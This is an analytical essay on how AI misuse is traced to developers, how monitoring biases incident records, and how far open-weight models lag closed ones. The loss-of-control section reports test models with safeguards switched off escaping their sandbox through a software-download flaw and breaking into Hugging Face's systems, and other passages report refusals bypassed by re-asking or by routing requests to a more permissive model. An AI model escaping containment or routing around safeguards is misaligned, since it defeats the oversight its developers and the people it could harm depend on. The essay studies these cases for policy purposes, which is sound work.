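There is no reliable figure for how often people trace a harmful output to the model, developer or user behind it. Success seems to depend largely on whether the victim could see which tool produced the output. Someone harmed by a conversation with ChatGPT usually knows which product they were using. Someone who gets a call in a cloned voice, or finds a fake nude of themselves online, encounters the output but not the tool that made it. Investigators may be able to show that AI was involved without learning which model it was or who used it.

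### Evidence that links an output to a model

The most useful evidence is usually the provider's log, a record of the requests a model received, its answers and the accounts involved. A log can identify both the model and the account, but several people may use one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller whose account passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some services keep no record of what users ask, and one operator in that report used such a service to hide its customers' requests.

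A watermark is part of the output itself, so it can help investigators who have no access to the log. Google's SynthID hides a pattern in the images Google's models make and in the words they choose. In December 2025, a fake photograph of Donald Trump using a walker spread on social media, and fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in it. The watermark pointed to a Google tool, but the AI Incident Database's *Unknown actors* page still lists the person who used it as unknown.

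Few companies watermark text. The Future of Life Institute found no text watermark from Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. OpenAI has developed one but held it back, partly because people can defeat it by altering the whole text and partly because it could stigmatise people writing in a second language. Google watermarks text, but only approved journalists, media professionals and researchers can use its online detector. Chinese rules require labels on AI-generated content, including content from the services of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

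A provenance record is information attached to a file about how it was made. OpenAI adds one to ChatGPT's images using a standard called C2PA, but people can remove it on purpose or lose it by accident. Some programs for running image models at home also write the names of the model and any add-ons into the file, which can help a lot in tracing the image if the user forgets to delete them.

Finally, a model may leave statistical traces in its outputs. A language model tends to favour certain words, and an image generator can leave faint regularities in the pixels. Researchers can train a classifier on the outputs of known models and use it to estimate which one a new output most resembles. The classifier gives only a probability, and it may identify a family of models rather than a single one, since thousands of modified models can share the same base. It may also point to the wrong developer.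 Anthropic reports that seven labs in China have covertly collected Claude's outputs to train their own models, and a model trained this way could leave some of the same traces as Claude.

| Evidence | What it can identify | If someone self-hosts the model | If someone edits the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's log | Model and account | The developer has no log | The log remains, but is harder to match to the output |
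| Watermark | Usually the developer | The user can leave it out | Light edits may leave it intact, heavy ones can destroy it |
| Provenance record | The tool, sometimes the settings | The user can leave it out | Easily lost |
| Statistical traces | The likely model family | Mostly remain, unless further training changes them | Become weaker |

Self-hosting therefore removes the strongest evidence and leaves the weakest. Police can still seize a suspect's computer and find the model on it, but only after they have identified a suspect.

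### AI-made images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse, according to the charity's *Harm without limits* (2026).

The problem's growth rate depends on what is counted. Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) reports a 14% increase in AI-generated imagery. The number of reports containing such material rose 154%, from 193 to 491, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the 14% figure counts the same kinds of material in both periods, the number of still images must have fallen, from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

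Offenders may have switched from images to video, since many more open video models came out that year. But the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* page points out that the video count also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. The charity cannot see material that offenders keep offline or share over encrypted networks, so the real total is probably much higher.

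It can be hard to tell whether AI made an image, let alone which model. Euronews reports that analysts label something as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, the victim says it is AI, or the creator has left information about how they made it. Some fakes are so realistic that analysts recognise them only because they know the child and know the event never happened. Of these clues, only the creator's information is likely to identify the model.

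The charity does have evidence that offenders prefer open-source models, which it calls their "tool of choice" because they run locally, accept any request and have no moderation. Offenders often combine them with a LoRA, a small add-on that changes what a model produces. Someone can train one to reproduce a particular child's likeness from 20 to 30 pictures, in as little as 15 minutes on an ordinary computer. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark web forum.

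Some forums warn members against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and a few ban people who try to use them for this purpose. Members worry that a company could keep their data and identify them. These offenders choose open models partly because the models leave little evidence, so we should expect tracing to fail most often for the people with the most to hide.

This is a judgment by analysts who watch such forums, though, not a measured share of the 8,029 items. Members of dark web forums are probably more careful than average. A teenager who uses a "nudify" app on a classmate's photograph, for example, may give little thought to logs.

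Closed models can also produce this material in large quantities. The Future of Life Institute cites researchers who estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children. The figure for children is nearly three times the Internet Watch Foundation's count for all of 2025, although the two don't measure the same thing. Outsiders could connect many of these images to xAI because people publicly asked Grok for them on X. If the same people had used a downloaded model at home, the images might have been counted without a company's name, or not counted at all.

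### Impersonation fraud and the incident databases

In June 2025, someone used a cloned voice and AI-written messages to impersonate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted at least five officials, including three foreign ministers. Although the targets were senior and the case received wide coverage, the AI Incident Database lists the user as unknown and names no company as the developer.

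The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms, compiled mostly from news stories. Each entry has fields for the developer of the AI system, the "deployer" who used it and the people it harmed. When editors can't name the developer, they enter a general description. The Rubio case, for example, appears on the page for *Deepfake technology developers*. Other entries are under *Unknown AI developers*, *Unnamed deepfake technology developers*, or similar labels for makers of synthetic audio, video and images.

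Adding up these labels would not give the number of untraced incidents, because one incident can have several of them, and some incidents have a general label even though the description names a tool. The entry on fake nudes of students at Westfield High School in New Jersey mentions an app called Clothoff, and the entry on a network of more than 160 fake news sites names ChatGPT and DALL-E 3, but both incidents are listed under "Deepfake technology developers".

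The database's own summaries allow a rougher check. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 109 incidents that the database added between February and April 2026. The largest group is 22 scams that used synthetic media, such as a fake Elton John video that led an Ohio man to authorise $20,000 in charges. Atherton discusses 18 of these scams and doesn't name the AI tool behind any of them. Atherton also discusses six cases of sexual images or harassment, and names a tool, Grok, in one. But in all five cases about chatbots and emotional harm or self-harm, Atherton names the product, ChatGPT in four and Google's Gemini in the other.

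These numbers are small and come from a summary, and the full entries may contain more information. The pattern is what we would expect, since in the chatbot cases the person harmed was generally also the user and knew which product they had opened, while in the scams the user was the criminal.

Fraud is also too common for this to be a minor gap. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies records from the same database, classed 329 of its 426 malicious-use incidents as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In the roundup before the one with the 22 scams, Atherton called deepfake fraud "a default business model".

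The totals are still a poor measure of how much fraud occurs. Atherton had been searching news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed, and at least nine of the 22 scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Several dated from 2024 or earlier. A different search would have produced a different total, and Atherton describes the record as a fraction of what happens.

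### What a provider can find in its own logs

Public databases also record few incidents compared with the number of cases one company can see. Globaia, which publishes a timeline of AI incidents, quotes a Stanford figure of 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts just for breaking its rules on hacking. An account is not the same as an incident, and many of these users may have done little damage. But news outlets would probably have reported few of the 832 cases.

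Anthropic's September 2026 findings on possible biological weapons work cover five cases. One began in May, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed work at a military research institute to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

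No victim or journalist could have reported this, because nothing had visibly happened. Whether it should count as misuse is also uncertain, since the same research can help develop vaccines and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. So logs can also produce false alarms, and a provider that investigates more will have more borderline cases to report.

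The investigation also showed the limits of what a provider can see. The platform's developer had built a system that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic could see this because the developer had used Claude to write some of the code, but its own logs did not show the other model's answers. In another case, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban had no effect on the finished system because it runs on local models.

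A fraud in the same report shows that tracing a harmful output can depend heavily on one company's decision to publish. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that advertised real people. About three in four profiles were AI personas, and over two weeks in April 2026 they talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude wrote the personas' messages, a second company's model suggested replies for the human workers, and a third model made the pictures. Users saw only the apps, so if one of them had complained to a newspaper, a database would probably have listed the developer as unknown, even though at least two developers were involved.

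Developers of open-weight models generally depend on others to report misuse, and criminals have no reason to report their own. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems' defences, got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to give instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons, and then informed Moonshot. CBS News reports that Mindgard had not heard back.

### How better monitoring distorts the record

The number of harmful outputs on record is the number that occurred multiplied by the share that someone detected and traced. If that share differs between two models, the model with fewer recorded cases may have produced more harmful outputs.

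| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases of misuse | 200 | 400 |
| Share detected and traced | 50% | 2% |
| Cases on record | 100 | 8 |

People misuse the open-weight model twice as often as the closed model, but the closed model has 12.5 times as many recorded cases. Someone who relied on those records would attribute 93% of the misuse to the closed model, which actually accounts for a third.

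If we knew the detection rates, we could divide each count by its rate and get back to 200 cases for the closed model and 400 for the open-weight one. But nobody knows the rates, and a small error in the open-weight model's rate would change its estimate a lot. Eight recorded cases would mean 800 actual cases if the rate were 1%, but only 80 if it were 10%, and then the closed model really would have more misuse. So a low count for an open-weight model doesn't prove that there is a large hidden problem either. Even if the rate were exactly 2%, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 170 to 790 cases, because eight is such a small number.

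The number of recorded cases can also change over time when the amount of misuse doesn't. Suppose the closed provider improves its monitoring and detects 75% of the same 200 cases. Its count rises from 100 to 150. Or suppose its bans lead the people behind 50 of those cases to switch to the open-weight model, where they do the same things. With the original detection rates, the closed model's count falls to 75 and the open one's rises to 9. The recorded total drops from 108 to 84, a fall of more than a fifth, although there are still 600 cases.

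The forums that warn offenders away from cloud services and the platform that sent refused requests to another model suggest that some people switch, but there is no good estimate of how many. Some banned users probably give up, which would reduce misuse, and others open a new account. The operator of the platform for life scientists was back within days.

The bias also affects comparisons between closed providers. One that never looks for misuse, or finds it and doesn't report it, can have a shorter record than one that investigates and publishes. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons. That doesn't mean only Claude had attracted such users. A bias in the other direction arises because journalists and lawyers focus more on famous companies, which also have far more users.

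### The index's record of major incidents

The AI Safety Index has an indicator for major safety incidents, which covers what happened and how the company responded. The indicator relies on publicly reported incidents, so it could have the same bias. The table summarises the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers.

| Company | Main incidents listed | How they became known |
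|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Spying campaign that used Claude; Claude's alleged role in a strike on an Iranian school | Anthropic's own investigation; news reports |
| OpenAI | Poisonings, shootings, an overdose and a suicide allegedly linked to ChatGPT | Police, prosecutors, lawsuits and news reports |
| Google DeepMind | Suicides allegedly linked to Gemini and to Character.AI, a company with ties to Google | Lawsuits |
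| Meta | Romantic and sexual chatbots available to minors | Lawsuit |
| xAI | Sexualised images from Grok, including of children | Researchers, news reports and a lawsuit |
| DeepSeek | Exposed user database; cyberattack on the company | Security researchers; DeepSeek |
| Z.ai | Collecting more user data than permitted | Chinese cybersecurity agency |
| Alibaba Cloud | AI agent that mined cryptocurrency during training | Alibaba's own paper |
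| Mistral | Theft of source code and training data | Hackers' threat to leak the data; Mistral |

The entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the three companies with open-weight flagships, concern leaks, privacy and attacks on the companies themselves. None is about someone using one of those models to harm others. Such misuse probably does happen, since people upload versions of a DeepSeek model for use in cyberattacks. The more plausible explanation for its absence is that misuse of a downloaded model is seldom publicly linked to the developer. For Mistral's entry, the Institute cites the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, so incidents missing from public databases can also be missing from the index.

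The reviewers don't seem to have mistaken a short list for a good record. Anthropic got the highest grade for current harms, a B-, even though its list included its own report of the spying campaign. OpenAI has one of the longest lists and got a C, while DeepSeek got a D- and Mistral an F. Like the fine-tuning indicator, this one has little effect on a company's overall score, about 0.07 if reviewers weight the domain's indicators equally.

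The bias matters more for the part of the indicator that covers companies' responses. Before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, and the suspect opened a second account that the company failed to detect. Reviewers can criticise OpenAI's decision because the conversations were logged and employees had read them. If the suspect had used a downloaded model, its developer would not have known about the conversations, so there would have been no such decision for reviewers to assess.

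An open-weight developer can therefore avoid this kind of failure by never being in a position to respond. It also can't earn credit as Anthropic did by finding the spying campaign, banning the accounts and notifying the targets. Giving Anthropic that credit requires some trust, since critics complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to verify its report.

The Institute could reduce the problem by stating whether each company can detect misuse of its models and how each incident was discovered. Readers could then treat an empty entry as mildly reassuring if the company monitors its users, and as missing information if it cannot.

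## Is it enough to rate the developers who reach dangerous capabilities first?

A rating of nine companies could still cover most of the danger from AI if the most dangerous abilities appear at those companies first and the world can adapt before other developers catch up. This is the best argument for how the current ratings choose companies, but it is stronger for some dangers than for others.

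### Why a few companies might be enough

Training a leading model is so expensive that few organisations can do it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, puts the cost at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of American firms involved at five to ten. Reviewers can keep up with a group that small. These companies also have reputations to protect, unlike an anonymous account that uploads modified models.

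Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legal rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Much of their reasoning also applies to ratings.

Their first reason is that models change faster than companies do. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced its o1 models, which get better results partly by computing for longer when someone asks a question. The smaller one, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A rule based on company spending would have covered OpenAI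 regardless of which models it built.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from any model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish a committee that was supposed to prevent such things. Testing the finished model would reveal none of this. They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but they have to supervise a bank continuously because a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

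The banking analogy works well for closed models, which a developer keeps running and changing. Published weights are more like the pill, because nothing the developer does afterwards makes the existing copies safer or more dangerous. Raters can judge a company's decision to publish, but the analogy gives them little reason to keep watching the developer after publication.

The argument for leaving out small companies is also weaker for ratings than for laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare startups the cost of complying with regulations, but a company can be graded without doing anything. Their other concern, the shortage of experts, also applies to a panel of seven reviewers. That is a practical reason to keep the list short, but it hardly justifies a limit of exactly nine companies.

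American legislators have proposed something similar in the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to developers with very large revenues and AI spending, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. Some supporters of open models still attacked the bill, because a regulator could later move the thresholds.

Pressure on a few companies can also affect models they don't control. As we saw, roughly three quarters of the modified models on Hugging Face come from model families released by four graded companies. If one of those companies removed hazardous material from its training data before a release, every modified version would start without that knowledge. Leading developers may also influence how fast their competitors improve. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that large-scale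 distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, a company that detects and blocks distillation makes other developers' models a little weaker for a while. Anthropic would benefit commercially from a crackdown on distillation, so Amodei's estimate deserves some caution.

It is less clear that public pressure changes what the companies do. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all weakened or sidestepped their voluntary promises within two years. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so it has a reason to stress the failure of voluntary ones. But the AI Safety Index gives its claim some support, since the top three companies' scores barely moved between the last two editions. The scores might have fallen further without public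 pressure, but nobody has shown this.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, and rules for the largest companies would not be enough. They think such rules would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would bring dangers of their own. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, but they recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

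### How far behind are open-weight models?

The case for the narrow focus therefore depends on the capability lag, or how long open-weight models take to catch up. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures the lag in hacking. The researchers tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model when it came out. For each, they looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

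One set of tests had 70 tasks, each on a specific skill, such as attacking a website, breaking a code or working out how a program functions without its source code. Eighteen required a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited someone with one to three years' experience in security, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight were for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

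The researchers also used simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The main one was the 32-step company network that UK AISI and CAISI also used to test Kimi K3. Each model generally had ten attempts.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
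| Narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Company network | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Company network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, which leaves out DeepSeek's poor result on the network. That's reasonable if we're interested in the best open-weight model available, because an attacker can choose GLM-5.2 instead.

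GLM-5.2 matched the February closed models at all four levels of difficulty, although the expert level had only eight tasks. On the network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The researchers cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. They treat the network results as weaker evidence because they have far fewer networks than tasks.

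The Institute's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag has probably shrunk since then, but it's hard to say by how much because the old and new ranges overlap and the new one is based on only a few models. CAISI separately estimated that GLM-5.2 lags by four months in hacking, which agrees with the result on narrow tasks.

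Estimates for other abilities vary more. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, says closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about a forty-fifth as much. A full network run of 100 million tokens cost around $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but the Institute ran the open-weight models through other providers. The cost per task also leaves out tasks that one of the models sometimes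 failed, where a cheap model might need many attempts, though an attacker could afford many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19 a run.

Safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the researchers got past this by simply asking again a few times.

The researchers didn't tune their setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the models may be somewhat better than the results suggest. But the simulated networks had no defenders, as in the Kimi K3 tests, so the results may also overstate how well the models would do in real attacks. The study covers only hacking, so it doesn't measure the lag in biology or chemistry.

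Another limit is that the study shows how old a closed model was when an open-weight one matched it, but not how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models. The best closed models had moved well ahead by July. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the network attack that GLM-5.2 had stalled on. AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

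Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies the risks of open-weight models, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that we might expect an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. He bases this on a lag of about six months.

### Protection, or only time to prepare?

A lag protects people only if they use it to prepare. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

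Suppose the best closed models learn to find a certain kind of flaw in January, and a company needs nine months to fix it in all its systems. If open-weight models catch up after eight months, the middle of the 2025 range, attackers using them have one month to exploit whatever the company hasn't fixed. If they catch up after five and a half months, the middle of the new range, the attackers have three and a half months. A company that needs only three months to fix the flaw is safe from these attackers in either case. So a shorter lag does the most damage to organisations that are slow to fix flaws, such as a hospital with old equipment and a small IT department. These organisations are also less likely to have access to the best closed models.

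The lag also gives raters a little time. The AI Safety Index comes out about twice a year, so perhaps one edition will appear after a closed model gains a dangerous ability and before a model that anyone can download does. If that edition doesn't cover the companies most likely to release the downloadable model, any warning about them will come too late to influence the release.

A few months helps far less in biology, where defence takes longer. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* quotes Amodei's worry that capable models might help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. Hardly any defences against such a danger could be ready by the time the open-weight model arrives.

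The lag may be no longer for biological capabilities than for hacking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which OpenAI ran in August 2025 before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had released that April. This is only one test, and answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

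### What one more model adds

Those results also show why marginal risk is hard to measure. The marginal risk of a model m is R(A + m) − R(A), where R(A) is the total risk with everything already available and R(A + m) is the total after someone adds m.

How much gpt-oss adds depends on what we compare it with. On OpenAI's test, two open-weight models that were already public, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. So gpt-oss seems to add little to a world that already has those models, but much more to one that has only search engines and textbooks. Zhang warns that such comparisons can mislead because people often struggle to agree on a baseline.

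The baseline also changes with every release. Suppose ten developers, one after another, each publish a model that makes successful attacks 5% more common than before. Each could truthfully say its own contribution was small, but after the tenth release attacks would be about 63% more common (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

The first developer to publish the weights of a model with a new dangerous ability adds most of the risk, and those who publish similar models the following month add much less. But the first company to develop an ability is often not the first to publish weights that have it. In hacking, the American closed developers generally reached each level first and restricted access with filters and account bans. Z.ai and Moonshot released downloadable models with similar abilities some months later. For someone the filters would have stopped, these later releases may matter more. Z.ai has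 a grade but Moonshot doesn't, so a rule that selects companies for reaching the frontier may or may not include the company that first makes a dangerous ability downloadable.

### The least guarded model that is good enough

Someone who wants to misuse AI can look for the least guarded model capable of the task instead of trying to defeat the industry's best safeguards. A widely shared forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, argues that the safeguards companies such as Anthropic train into their closed models offer little or no defence against the dangers of open models.

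Suppose, for illustration, that five models are equally capable, and getting dangerous help from them costs $50,000, $20,000, $10,000, $300 and $50. The high figures might represent weeks of expert work on a jailbreak, and the lowest might be the cost of running a copy whose safeguards someone else has already removed. The average cost is $16,070. The table shows what happens if developers improve their safeguards.

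| Change | Average cost | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16,070 | $50 |
| The best-guarded model goes from $50,000 to $100,000 | $26,070 | $50 |
| The least guarded model goes from $50 to $5,000 | $17,060 | $300 |
| The two least guarded models both go to $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

Doubling the cost of misusing the best-guarded model raises the average cost by more than 60%, but doesn't stop anyone from misusing the cheapest one. Fixing only the cheapest model doesn't help much either, because the next cheapest costs $300 to misuse. Safety grades for leading companies could therefore all improve while misuse remained just as cheap.

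The real gap between well-guarded and poorly guarded models may be just as large. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the best current methods for training a closed model to resist tricky requests usually take over a million hours of computing on specialised chips. He estimates that fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, or to sharpen its harmful abilities, costs hundreds of dollars, or a few thousand at most. Once one person has done this and uploaded the result, nobody else has to pay for it. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that when the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models, those with their safeguards removed failed every time.

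But the example assumes that the five models are equally capable, and the capability lag means they aren't. A misuser pays the lowest cost among the models that are good enough for a particular task. Suppose the $300 and $50 models are six months behind the other three. For an attack that only the newest models can carry out, the lowest cost is $10,000 today, and it falls to $50 once the weaker models catch up. During those six months, the cost depends on the safeguards on the worst-guarded leading model, which company ratings cover fairly well. Afterwards, the same safeguards have much less effect on someone who is willing to look for a less guarded model.

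The example also ignores that most people don't compare their options carefully. A terrorist group may use the chatbot its members already have on their phones. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a researcher who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria reports that they had used major frontier systems since 2023 to make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and avoid detection. The interviews don't show how common this is in other groups, and former fighters may exaggerate or misremember. Still, they suggest that familiarity can matter more than finding the weakest safeguards. The leading chatbots may not have refused often enough to make anyone switch, since American government investigators found in November that four of them would produce viable plans for attacks. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future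 of Terrorism* likewise predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software.

Suppose 70 of every 100 people with harmful intentions use only the popular chatbots, and the other 30 search for the cheapest model. Better safeguards on the chatbots might then stop many of the 70 without changing the lowest cost in the table. Nobody knows the real split, but the 30 are probably more determined and skilled, so they might well do most of the serious harm.

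People also differ in what they can do with a model. Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A single price leaves out most of these. Almost no one can run Kimi K3 at home, however few safeguards it has, and a beginner might never manage a jailbreak that takes an expert an afternoon. A price also leaves out the risk of being caught, so someone might reasonably prefer a $300 model on their own computer to a $50 one on a company's server that keeps logs.

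Casper applies similar reasoning to terrorism. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack might happen. Casper defines a major event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. He told the Harvard Gazette that the first such event would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed frontier model or an open-weight model.

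If he is right, companies' safeguards matter a lot, but their average grade is the wrong measure of the risk. For closed models, the grade of the leading company with the weakest safeguards would be more informative. xAI, for example, got an F for current harms in the AI Safety Index. For open-weight models, a rating might cover the developer but would rarely cover whoever removed the safeguards. The forecast would look wrong if the first major attack relied on a closed model with strong safeguards.

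### Dangers that start inside a developer

The danger discussed so far comes from people who use a model to do harm. In a loss of control, an AI system does something harmful that its developer didn't intend and fails to prevent. This can happen before anyone outside the company has access to the model, so the argument about the least guarded model doesn't apply. Focusing on the leading developers makes much more sense for this risk.

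The best-known example is the break-in at Hugging Face, described in Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and another model to test their hacking abilities. Their only route to the internet was through a program for downloading software. The models found an unknown flaw in that program, got out, and worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. Acting throughout without human instruction, they broke into its systems over about four days and copied parts of three private datasets.

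Accounts differ on the circumstances. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, a former head of AI security at Meta, says the models were in training and had already escaped within OpenAI's systems before reaching Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed the earlier escapes and thought it had fixed the problem. In either version, OpenAI made the decisions that mattered: how to isolate the models, how closely to watch them and what to do after the first warning.

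A company rating can examine decisions like these. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the break-in, and that companies need organisational standards to ensure they use them. It also calls for laws that make companies liable for what their agents do. Saxe similarly blames the culture at leading developers, which he compares to that of a graduate student laboratory, with people working sixty-hour weeks to get products out. A test of the finished model wouldn't reveal much about a company's culture or standards, but a survey of employees or an inspection of security procedures might.

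The leading developers will probably also be the first to build models capable enough for a loss of control to be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten argues that if the big companies had their own models under control, the threat of open-weight models taking over would be limited, because closed models would still be about six months ahead. This assumes that the lead lasts and that the companies get their models under control, which, according to the blog, nobody currently knows how to do.

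Even here, the current ratings don't cover everyone. Saxe says that similar incidents have happened at Anthropic, Meta, the model-testing company Irregular and the UK's AI safety institute. The last two aren't rated developers, but they run powerful models in conditions where an escape is possible. Open-weight agents could also get out of control on somebody else's servers, where the original developer couldn't stop them. Frontier developers are still the obvious place to start, because they have the strongest models and often run them without the safeguards that the public encounters.

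### Do open models help defenders?

Hugging Face's response to the break-in is also the best-known example used to argue that open models make people safer. After the closed models refused to help, its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, work out a timeline and find out which passwords and keys the intruders had touched. By then they had detected and contained the attack themselves, without any warning from OpenAI.

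The incident shows that badly aimed safeguards can hurt defenders, but not quite that defenders need open weights. The closed models failed because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and a developer can partly fix this by checking who its customers are. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face wider access through a programme for trusted organisations. But a company under attack may still need an open-weight model, because it may not have time to apply for such a programme and may not want to send its security records to another firm, especially the one whose models had broken in.

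Nvidia and 24 other companies and groups argued for open models in a July 24, 2026 letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They wrote that relying only on closed models creates single points of failure (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). They also said that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, while a large community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*). They asked American lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions". More companies signed later, including OpenAI.

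According to NTV's *Yapay zekada açık kaynak savaşı. Dev teknoloji şirketlerinden ortak bildiri* (2026), the signatories conceded that published weights leave the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to track. They still thought a ban was the wrong response. Many signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Hugging Face hosts them and Mistral makes them.

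The argument about examining models for weaknesses comes from open-source software and only partly applies to AI models. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation says that people can fix the flaws in open models because everyone can see them. That helps a business that installs the improved version, but someone who wants the flaw can keep the old copy. When programmers fix a hole in ordinary software, attackers can no longer use it to get into computers that have installed the fix.

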